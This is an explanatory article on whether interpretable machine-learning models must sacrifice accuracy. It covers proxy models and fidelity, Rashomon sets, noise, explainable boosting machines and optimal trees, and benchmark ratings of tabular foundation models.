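# The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in machine learning, and the use of proxy models and extracted rules to explain opaque systems

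## What is the supposed trade-off, and where do proxy models come in?

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the idea, common in machine learning, that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. If this is right, anyone who has to explain a model's decisions must accept worse predictions. One proposed way to avoid this is to keep the accurate but opaque model and explain it with a proxy model, which is a simpler model that imitates it.

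Suppose a bank in the United States uses a model to score loan applications and turns one applicant down. The bank must give the applicant the principal reasons in writing, and those reasons must name specific inputs that the model considered, as Hall, Cox and colleagues explain in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021). The bank can use a model that its staff can read and take the reasons straight from it, or use a model that nobody can read and work out the reasons afterwards by some other method.

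### How a model learns, and what makes it readable

To build its model, the bank puts past loans in a table with one row per loan and one column for each fact about the borrower, such as income, debts or length of credit history. A last column records whether the borrower repaid. Data in this form is called tabular data, and the facts the model uses as inputs are its features. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes closely. The bank then tests the model on loans it held back from training, because a model can do well on its training loans just by memorising them. Accuracy is how well the predictions match the true outcomes on the held-back loans, measured most simply as the percentage the model gets right.

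An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow. What counts as readable varies by field, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that there can be no all-purpose definition. Usually the model has a restricted form. For tabular data the restriction is often on size, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Three forms come up constantly:

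- A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Do the applicant's debts exceed 40% of a year's income? If so, has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? Each path ends in a prediction, and the answers along the path are the reasons for it.
- A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules that the reader goes down until one applies. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal-justice data in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. That is the entire model.
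- A generalized additive model, or GAM, has one curve per feature and adds up their heights. The curve for income might climb steeply and then level off. An applicant's score is the height of the income curve at their income, plus the height of the debt curve at their debt, and so on, and a reader can look at every curve.

Even a decision tree can be hard to interpret. Rudin points out that older tree-building methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy, and few people could follow a tree that large.

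Opaque models are too large or complex for a person to follow from input to output. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, often a hundred or more. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers it learned in training. An engineer can inspect any single step, but there are too many steps, and they depend on each other too much, for this to explain the model's output.

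Rudin also uses "black box" for models that their owners keep secret. This is a different problem from complexity, because publishing a large neural network would not make it easier to understand. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would be interpretable if the owner did.

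### Accuracy, fidelity and understanding

A proxy model, or surrogate model, is a simpler model trained to imitate an opaque model's outputs. The bank could run several thousand applications through its neural network, record the network's answers, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them. The tree learns from the network's predictions, not from records of who repaid. A global surrogate imitates the network across all applications, while a local surrogate does so only for applications similar to a particular one. Rule extraction, which overlaps with surrogate modeling, means deriving if-then rules or a decision tree from a trained opaque model. The idea dates back to at least 1995, when *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its answers.

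A proxy needs a measure of its own. Fidelity, in its simplest form, is the share of inputs on which the proxy and the opaque model agree. Write *f* for the opaque model, *g* for the proxy, and *y* for the true outcome of an input *x*. Over *n* test inputs:

accuracy of *g* = (number of inputs where *g*(*x*) = *y*) / *n*

fidelity of *g* = (number of inputs where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*

The only change is that the opaque model's output replaces the truth. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls the opaque model an "oracle" in this role.

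People often confuse fidelity with accuracy, but the two can differ. If the bank's network is right about 900 of 1,000 test applicants and the tree agrees with the network on 950, the tree's fidelity is 95%. Its accuracy could be as low as 85%, if the network was right about all 50 applicants on whom they disagree, or as high as 95%, if the network was wrong about all 50. Two models' accuracies can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which the models disagree. However, models with the same accuracy can still disagree often. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 200 applicants in 1,000, if they make their mistakes on different people. So a readable model that predicts as well as the network does not necessarily explain it.

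A faithful proxy also has to reproduce the network's mistakes. If the network rejects a creditworthy borrower, the tree should too, because the borrower wants to know why the network rejected them. A tree that corrected the error would be more accurate, but it would explain that borrower's rejection less well.

A proxy with high average fidelity may still give a single applicant a wrong explanation. In Rudin's example, a proxy agrees with the original model 90% of the time, so it is wrong the other 10%, and no one can be certain which explanations are wrong. Agreement on outputs is also a fairly weak test, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) sets a stricter standard by defining fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms the model actually used.

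How well a person understands the explanation is a separate matter, and comparing outputs cannot measure it. A tree with 5,000 branches might copy the network perfectly but be too large for the applicant to understand, while a clear two-line rule might misdescribe the network. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) therefore requires an explanation to be both understandable and faithful, and notes that it is hard to achieve both at once. A proxy small enough to read may be too small to imitate the original well. Craven and Shavlik were already judging their trees by all three criteria, and reported that the trees were accurate, comprehensible and highly faithful to the networks.

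### The DARPA chart

The best-known graph of the trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed it to researchers considering applying to the agency's new programme on explainable AI. The vertical axis is prediction accuracy and the horizontal axis is explainability. Deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, is at the accurate and unexplainable end, and decision trees are at the opposite end.

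The chart was an illustration, not a plot of measured results. Neither axis has a scale, and the word "notional" appears on the slide. Gunning and Aha also called the chart notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), and wrote only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. DARPA used the chart to show that it wanted new methods that were more explainable at the same level of performance.

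Others have treated the figure as more than that. Rudin objects that it was not based on data and that it is unclear what experiment could have produced it. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair. *Psychological AI* also criticizes the missing data and the unmarked axes. These objections don't refute the trade-off itself, which has to be judged on other evidence. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence that the trade-off holds as a general rule, but grants that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

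Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tried to measure both accuracy and explainability. They trained five kinds of model on two medical tasks, detecting heart disease from a table of 303 patients with 13 features each and detecting tumours in 3,762 brain scans. They measured accuracy by splitting the data into 15 parts and testing on each part in turn. To measure explainability, they recruited medical students online, showed them how each model presented a particular prediction, and asked them to rate the explanation from 1 to 7. After discarding careless responses, they had 201 participants, about half for each task.

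| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between two classes) | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

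The neural network was the most accurate and got the lowest ratings, which fits the chart, but the other models did not follow a curve. Herm and colleagues found three clusters of ratings, with the two tree-based models at the top, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the network at the bottom. Linear regression, which earlier diagrams put at the most explainable end, was less accurate than the decision tree and got lower ratings. On the heart data, it was also the only model whose accuracy differed significantly from the others'.

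Both the explainability ratings and the accuracy figures have weaknesses. Participants saw only some of the random forest's 100 trees, which probably raised its ratings. They also rated how good an explanation seemed, and the study did not test whether they understood it. Linear regression was right on 44.5% of the brain scans, but answering "no tumour" every time would have been right on 55%, so some of the accuracy gap must come from using a method badly suited to images. The study is decent evidence against a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but much weaker evidence about how much accuracy a well-built readable model would lose.

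### The question for robots, and three routes to an explanation

DARPA's programme began in May 2017. That month, *Science Robotics* published a short policy article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017). *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* discusses machines such as self-driving cars that decide whether an object is a pedestrian, and security robots that decide whether a person is a threat. It argues that such machines raise the same issues of fairness and accountability as credit-scoring software, and that regulators should not treat the two separately.

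They left open the question of how to design systems that people can interpret without sacrificing performance. Robotics, they wrote, needs methods that provide legally required explanations "without significantly hampering performance", and they suggested proxy or simplified models and rule extraction as examples. They tested none of these. They described the conflict between interpretability and accuracy as something people often perceive, without calling it a fact. In their reading, European data-protection law probably required only a general overview of how a system works.

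A robot's behavior is harder to explain than a loan decision. The explanation must cover the robot's policy, the function it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Those observations may be camera images instead of a dozen named columns, and the robot acts repeatedly, with each action helping to create the situation it faces next. Even so, the three options are the same as the bank's.

One option is to use an interpretable model from the start. The reasons the bank gives the applicant are then the ones that produced the decision, so there is no separate explanation whose fidelity has to be checked. The model may be less accurate, however, and harder to build. Rudin, who favours this approach, concedes that finding the best small model is computationally hard and requires experts who know the field.

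Another option is to keep the opaque model and explain it through a proxy. DARPA called this "model induction" and made it one of the programme's three strategies, alongside interpretable models and "deep explanation", which meant altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features. With a proxy, the opaque model still makes every decision, so accuracy does not fall. This is attractive in robotics, where a less capable controller may be dangerous. However, the proxy's explanation may not be faithful to the model. The bank tells the applicant why the tree would have refused the loan, but the network may have refused it for a different reason.

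The bank's remaining option is to query the opaque model directly, without building a proxy model, by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. It might find that the same application with $1,000 less debt would have succeeded, which is Rudin's example of a counterfactual explanation. Or it might measure how much each input contributed to the refusal, using the "Quantitative Input Influence" measures that *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes. Direct querying covers only the particular questions that someone thought to ask. TREPAN also queries its network, but it uses the outputs to build a tree that someone can read as a whole.

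Those answers at least come from the model that made the decision. Rudin cautions that the smallest change that would reverse a refusal may differ between applicants. Paying off $1,000 may be easy for one person and out of reach for another, and the bank's data may not show who can afford it. Wachter and colleagues also considered a broader version of this approach, in which auditors would test a system's inputs and outputs or certify the system before deployment. They left open whether that would satisfy the law.

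## Why might a readable model be less accurate, and why might it not?

The argument that readability reduces accuracy is that it narrows the choice of models. The readable models are a subset of all the models the bank is willing to consider, so the best model overall must be at least as accurate as the best readable one. Requiring readability therefore reduces accuracy unless the best model overall is itself readable.

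This is correct, but it compares the best model in each class, and the bank does not know which models those are. It has to pick one using a limited number of past loans, and a larger class gives it more ways to pick badly. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) built a formal account of the trade-off around this point in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that someone has marked each model in *H* as interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. They then asked how accuracy changes when the algorithm may choose only from the models marked interpretable.

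### Approximation error and estimation error

Write *R*(*h*) for the risk of a model *h*, meaning the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Let *R\**(*H*) be the lowest risk of any model in *H*, and let *ĥ* be the model that the algorithm actually picks. Then:

*R*(*ĥ*) = *R\**(*H*) + [*R*(*ĥ*) − *R\**(*H*)]

*R\**(*H*) is the approximation error, which remains even if the algorithm makes the best possible choice. The part in brackets is the estimation error, the extra risk from choosing with limited data. Moving from *H* to *I* cannot lower the approximation error, but it may reduce the estimation error by more than the approximation error rises.

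In an invented example, the best model of any kind would misjudge 18% of future applicants, and the best readable model 20%. With only 500 past loans to learn from, the algorithm might pick a model 6 points worse than the best if it can choose any kind, but only 2 points worse than the best readable model if it must choose a readable one. The bank would then misjudge 24% of applicants with the unrestricted choice and 22% with the readable model. With a million loans, the algorithm would come close to the best model in both cases, and the readable model would be about 2 points worse.

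The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. If it exceeds the number of loans in the training data, the class may contain a model that fits those data perfectly even when the outcomes are random. If the algorithm picks the model with the fewest training errors, the estimation error is at most on the order of √(*d*/*m*), where *d* is the VC dimension and *m* is the number of training cases. The readable models are a subset of the larger class, so their VC dimension is no higher, and neither is this limit on their estimation error.

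However, this is only an upper limit on estimation error, and a flexible class can do far better than its limit suggests. Dziugaite and colleagues also point out an exception that favours large classes. If a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink much faster, like *d*/*m*. Ignoring constants, a flexible class with *d* = 100 and 10,000 training cases would then have an estimation error of about 1%. A readable class with *d* = 10 but no nearly perfect model would have a limit of about 3%. In that case, restricting the choice to readable models might not reduce either kind of error.

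The same reasoning applies to a bank that keeps an opaque model but requires that a small proxy be able to imitate it closely. Explaining a finished model through a proxy doesn't change the model's accuracy, but requiring a close proxy in advance excludes some models, which can also lower accuracy.

Even when an accurate readable model exists, finding it can take much more computation than finding an unreadable one, sometimes too much to be practical. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow a textbook example in which the right rule has the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are each a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule might be short enough to read easily. But unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form in a reasonable time as the number of features grows. An algorithm can do so if it is allowed to write the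 rule as a long list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 possible requirements of this kind, so the result may be unreadable.

### An example with two switches

The loss of accuracy also depends on which type of readable model the analyst chooses. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation logicians call "exclusive-or". A model has to use the switch positions to predict whether the light is on, and all four combinations are equally common.

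Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A decision tree with four leaves checks one switch, then the other, and is right every time. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each switch position a number and adds the two numbers. Neither switch is informative by itself, since the light is on half the time whichever way that switch is set. If an analyst fits the GAM by the usual method, logistic regression, it will therefore give every case a 50% chance and score 50%. Someone who chose the numbers purely to maximise accuracy could get 75%, by predicting "on" whenever at least one switch is up.

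No additive model can do better than that. Write *s* for the total score of a combination. Because each total is just a sum of two numbers,

*s*(up, down) + *s*(down, up) = *s*(up, up) + *s*(down, down)

Getting all four cases right requires both scores on the left to be above the cut-off for predicting "on" and both scores on the right to be below it, which is impossible if the two sides are equal.

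The GAM fails because it cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Readability is not the cause, since the tree is readable too. Adding a column that records whether the switches differ would bring the GAM up to 100%. Even a tree can fail here, depending on the algorithm that builds it. Many such algorithms choose one question at a time, taking whichever helps most immediately. Neither question helps until the data has been split on the other, so the algorithm might stop without making a split. Few real tables are likely to be this extreme, since features that interact are usually also somewhat predictive on their own.

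Now suppose a fault reverses the light at random 30% of the time. Nothing in the data predicts the fault, so no model can be right more than 70% of the time on average. A model that had accuracy *a* before now has accuracy 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*), or 0.3 + 0.4*a*:

| Model | No fault | 30% random faults |
|---|---|---|
| Four-leaf tree | 100% | 70% |
| Best possible additive model | 75% | 60% |
| Additive model from logistic regression | 50% | 50% |

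The noise shrinks every gap to 40% of its former size but does not change the order, and the best additive model is still 10 points worse than the tree. But noise lowers accuracy further for models that fit the training data too closely. A model that memorised one past observation of each combination and repeated it would be perfect without the fault. With it, the model is right only 58% of the time, because the fault may have affected either the old observation or the new one.

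What counts as noise depends on which columns are in the table. If the fault happened mostly in damp weather, adding a humidity column would make part of the noise predictable, perhaps by a complicated rule.

### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

The statistician Leo Breiman helped create CART, a widely used algorithm for building decision trees, and later developed random forests. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called the trade-off the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

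As evidence, Breiman compared single CART trees with forests on ten data sets. The forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. The switch example suggests that the gain would be this small if diabetes is hard to predict from the eight recorded variables, but Breiman's comparison cannot establish that this is the reason.

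In the same paper, Breiman pointed out that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman took this as a reason not to trust the picture from any one model, but he did not treat it as a way out of the Occam dilemma.

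The journal printed a reply from Bruce Hoadley, who had worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac. Its scorecards were GAMs that divided each characteristic of a borrower into intervals and gave each interval a number of points. Hoadley had once tried to improve on them. He had 36 characteristics available and found that every model using 27 or more did equally well on the test data, so he kept the one with 27. He then tried adding adjustments for interactions, but none helped. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and Hoadley's "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed it.

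Hoadley suggested that some characteristics stood in for interactions the model left out, much as the extra column would in the switch example. He also jokingly proposed a "Ping-Pong theorem", which said that Fair, Isaac could build a scorecard that beat Breiman's best random forest if he revealed how well it did, and that Breiman could then beat the scorecard.

This is useful evidence from people whose customers insisted on readable models, but it is limited. Hoadley gave detailed results for one data set and wrote that he could not claim the method would work on every data set. The Fat Scorecard was also less simple than it sounds, with 162 separate point values. A typical scorecard used about 15 characteristics, and Hoadley did not test whether customers could follow the larger one. Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception.

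### From many good models to a simple one

Later researchers used Breiman's Rashomon effect to argue against his Occam dilemma. If a great many models are about equally good, it would be surprising if all of them were complicated. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this intuition into theorems. For a class of models *F*, let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of model *f* on the training data, such as its share of wrong answers, and let *f̂* be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

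{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + *θ* }

where *θ* is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and *θ* is 1%, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls within the set.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with loan data that FICO (the current name of Hoadley's company) released for a competition on explaining opaque models. Several kinds of model had similar accuracy but relied on different columns. Scrambling a column of outside risk estimates raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees (a large sequence of trees that correct each other's errors) but by only 2% for logistic regression. A tree with seven leaves and a GAM with no interactions both matched the opaque models, although the organisers had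 thought that no accurate readable model existed for this data.

In one theorem, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of all models are good, the chance that 500 random draws include at least one good model is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only one model in 10,000 is good, the chance is about 5%. This shows why the size of the Rashomon set might matter, but they acknowledge that the setup is artificial, because nobody picks a readable class at random. Additive models, for example, all have the same limitation, and in the switch example without the fault, none of them is nearly as accurate as the tree.

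Another theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance *δ* of it, and the loss must be smooth, so that nearby models have similar losses. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius *δ*, each ball contains a simple model. A larger set therefore contains more good simple models.

This conclusion depends largely on the closeness condition. If every good complex model has a close simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and smoothness ensures that this neighbour is nearly as accurate, however many other good models there are. A large Rashomon set adds more simple models to choose from, but its size does not establish that the readable class comes close to the good models. Rudin and colleagues argue that closeness is a reasonable assumption for trees, since small trees can approximate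 larger ones. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and some depend on the true distribution of future cases, which nobody can observe.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends checking indirectly for a large Rashomon set by running several very different algorithms on the data. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for, though this is a correlation and not a guarantee. Semenova and colleagues also gradually increased the complexity of the models on 52 public data sets. In every case, the training error fell at first, while the share of good models in the class grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the share began to shrink. They found that this turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

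### Why noise matters

Many data sets have large Rashomon sets, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that the cause is often noise in the outcomes. For example, whether someone will be arrested within two years of leaving prison depends partly on things no one could have recorded beforehand, such as whether they find a job.

Their argument has four steps:

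1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the variance of its loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After someone flips 30% of the labels at random, the model is wrong 34% of the time and the variance is about 0.22.
2. Higher variance makes results on the training data a worse guide to results on new data, so overfitting becomes more likely.
3. An analyst who tests on held-out data notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models.
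4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will do.

Semenova and colleagues supported several of these steps with experiments. When they added noise to four data sets, testing on held-out data favoured shallower trees. On 14 data sets, the share of good trees fell as they allowed deeper trees. They also proved a version of this result for decision trees, assuming that some features are too weak to build a good tree from and that the leaves of good trees are mostly right. In a separate experiment on 12 data sets, randomly flipping up to a quarter of the labels increased the average number of good trees. But they say the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and they have no theorem guaranteeing that more noise gives a more diverse set.

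The switch example gives a simpler reason for the link, at least when errors are purely random. Noise shrinks the gaps in accuracy between models, so more of them fall within any fixed margin *θ*. If the fault reversed the light 45% of the time, the tree would be right 55% of the time and the best additive model 52.5%. With a margin of 3 points, both would be in the Rashomon set, but mainly because even the best model would be only slightly better than guessing.

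Step 4 compares simple models only with the best model in the simple class, which may be much worse than the best model overall. Step 3 is meant to rule this out, because the analyst should switch to the simpler class only if it does at least as well on held-out data. The argument does not apply where a complex model still does clearly better on that data.

Whether a trade-off exists also depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy. If the user accepts a larger loss, more models count as accurate. A difference of one percentage point might not matter to a small lender but could mean thousands of wrong decisions for a large one.

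### How far the argument reaches

Rudin's 2018 case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions rests partly on the claim that they usually sacrifice little or no accuracy, and partly on doubts about whether proxies are faithful. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that an opaque model is ever necessary for such decisions. But Rudin made the claim about accuracy for structured data whose features are already meaningful, such as age or number of past offences, unlike the pixels of an image. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz emphasise this restriction in *Shaking up the dogma*.

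Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sided with Hoadley, arguing that his experience was the norm. On this account, Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the simple models he had in mind were too simple. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A GAM can represent that shape, but a linear model cannot, because its score has to rise or fall steadily with age. CART builds its trees by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall, which would have been impractical on the computers of 1984. Current algorithms can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Breiman's experiments therefore measured the accuracy lost by using a CART tree, which may be more than a better tree would lose.

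That is a good objection to Breiman's general conclusion, but it does not show that better trees would have closed the gaps he found. Some of those gaps were large, and several were on tasks such as recognising letters and digits, where Rudin's theory does not predict that a simple model will do well.

Rudin now divides problems into noisy ones, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and non-noisy ones, where the inputs determine the outcome, as with whether a picture contains a chair. Neural networks do extremely well on non-noisy problems such as vision and language, Rudin writes, but "haven't made a dent" on many noisy ones, "because they can't". This fits Rudin's experience of predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from records that included dispatchers' typed notes and data on cables going back to the 1880s. No complex method improved on logistic regression,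 and engineers could comment on the simple models and help find mistakes in the data.

The theorems do not fully support "because they can't." They give conditions under which a good simple model exists, but do not show that every noisy problem meets them. A problem can also be both noisy and complex. In the switch example with a 30% fault, the outcomes are very noisy, but the additive model still loses 10 points. A problem may also be noisy only because its table leaves out relevant information. A lender that adds each applicant's full transaction history may find that some defaults that looked random were predictable, though perhaps not with a short list of rules.

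Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain definitions of fairness are incompatible. They argue that a general proof would be difficult because accuracy has a precise definition, while interpretability is vague and depends on context. As the switch example shows, it is possible to prove that a particular class of models falls short on a particular problem, but changing the class or adding a column can remove the gap.

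They conclude that whether there is a trade-off depends on the task, the data and the techniques available. They suggest that researchers might first succeed with an opaque model and later learn enough from it to build a simpler one that is about as accurate. Their example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tried this with it. Physics offers some support for this idea. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat interpretability as a choice that modellers make, and class both Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity as interpretable. Breiman had used the same two theories to argue the opposite, that science moves from simple models to complex ones because the complex ones are more accurate.

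Grote and Buchholz also think the trade-off disappears when one goal is clearly more important than the other. In their view, accurate predictions of protein structure currently matter more than understanding how proteins fold, so choosing the opaque model is easy. Even so, scientists who use AlphaFold give up some understanding to get its accuracy, and a bank with a legal duty to give reasons may not be free to make the same choice.

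## How large is the accuracy gap on tabular data?

On most tabular datasets, a well-built interpretable model predicts nearly as well as the opaque models that were standard until about 2024. It trails the newest opaque models by more. Estimates of the gap depend on which models a study compares, including which interpretable ones.

### The strongest readable models

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is usually among the most accurate readable models. It is a GAM, but it builds its curves from boosted trees. LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular opaque models, also consist of boosted trees, but each of their trees can use any of the features. In an EBM, each tree can use only one. On the bank's loan data, the algorithm works like this:

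1. It gives every applicant the same starting score.
2. It fits a very small tree that predicts the remaining errors from income alone, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the scores.
3. It does the same with debts, then with length of credit history, and so on through all the features. Then it returns to income and goes round again, often thousands of times. The steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters.
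4. It adds up all the income trees. They depend on nothing but income, so their sum is a single income curve. The other features get their curves in the same way.
5. It looks for the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors most, and fits a term for each of the best pairs.

The finished model has the form

score(*x*) = *β* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

where *β* is a constant, *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, and *f*ⱼₖ is the term for a pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map. In the hallway example, a single term for the two switches would bring the model up to 100%. But pairs make a model harder to read. To see the effect of income, a reader has to combine the income curve with every heat map that includes income.

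Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, or GOSDT, is a method for building small trees. Instead of choosing one question at a time, it searches for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases the tree gets wrong + *λ* × number of leaves

where *λ* is a penalty that the analyst sets. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it removes more than one percentage point of error. In the hallway example, a tree with a single leaf is wrong half the time and costs 0.51. Splitting on one switch adds a leaf but removes no errors, so the cost rises to 0.52. The four-leaf tree makes no errors and costs 0.04. GOSDT finds it because it compares whole trees.

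There are far too many trees to check individually, so GOSDT calculates the lowest loss that a partly built tree could still reach, and abandons it if a finished tree already has a lower loss. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that the guarantee of finding the best tree covers yes-or-no features. An analyst must first turn a column such as income into questions like "Is it above $40,000?"

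### Studies that found little or no gap

There has long been evidence that interpretable models do well on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data.

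In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven generalized additive models (GAMs), including newer kinds, with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in all, and also examined the plots that the GAMs produced. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

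That conclusion means the more readable model is not always less accurate, but there could still be a modest average gap, or a large gap on some tables. The comparison also covered only "commonly used" models. The most accurate opaque models of 2026 were not in common use then, and most did not exist.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They tested nine readable methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with four methods, including EBMs, in both groups. For predicting numbers, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, at the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were of little use in predicting which method would do best. They also found an "interpretability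 tax" in computing time, since methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

This is useful to someone who has already decided to use a readable model. But Billa and colleagues count all 16 entries as interpretable, so their study mainly compares readable models with one another and cannot measure how much accuracy the bank would lose by choosing one. They cite Kruschel and colleagues for evidence on that question.

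### Tabular foundation models

Opaque models have meanwhile improved a great deal. Normally, the bank would train a model on its own past loans. It can instead use a tabular foundation model, a large neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. The bank gives the network its past loans, with their outcomes, and the new applications, and the network predicts the outcomes of those applications without further training. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reusing one prediction procedure across different tables.

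One recent example is the model in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It has about 29 million parameters and was trained only on artificial tables. A program made each table by generating a random network of causes and effects, then turning some of its variables into columns.

Foundation models are opaque in an additional way, because the past loans are part of the input, and adding or removing some of them can change the prediction for a new applicant. When the bank trains its own neural network, it at least gets a fixed model of its loans to study. Cai and colleagues followed individual predictions through a foundation model called TabICLv2 and found that about 84% of the movement in its predictions took place in the last third of its layers. This shows roughly where in the network the prediction forms, but not which facts about an applicant led to it.

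### The TabArena ratings

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) created *TabArena*, a benchmark to which other researchers can keep adding models. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and datasets with other problems. The task is to predict a category in 38 of the datasets and a number in the other 13. The benchmark began with 16 models, including the EBM. At that time, foundation models led on small datasets, but the strongest of them could handle at most 10,000 training rows. Boosted trees were still competitive.

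By October 2026, the leaderboard had 99 rows, and foundation models held at least the top 19. Cheng and colleagues print it in full. These are some of the rows:

| Model | Elo rating | Improvability | Error if the best model's error is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 10.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 10.8 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% | 12.1 |
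| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 12.6 |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 22.2% | 12.8 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,184 | 21.3% | 12.7 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% | 13.9 |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 15.1 |

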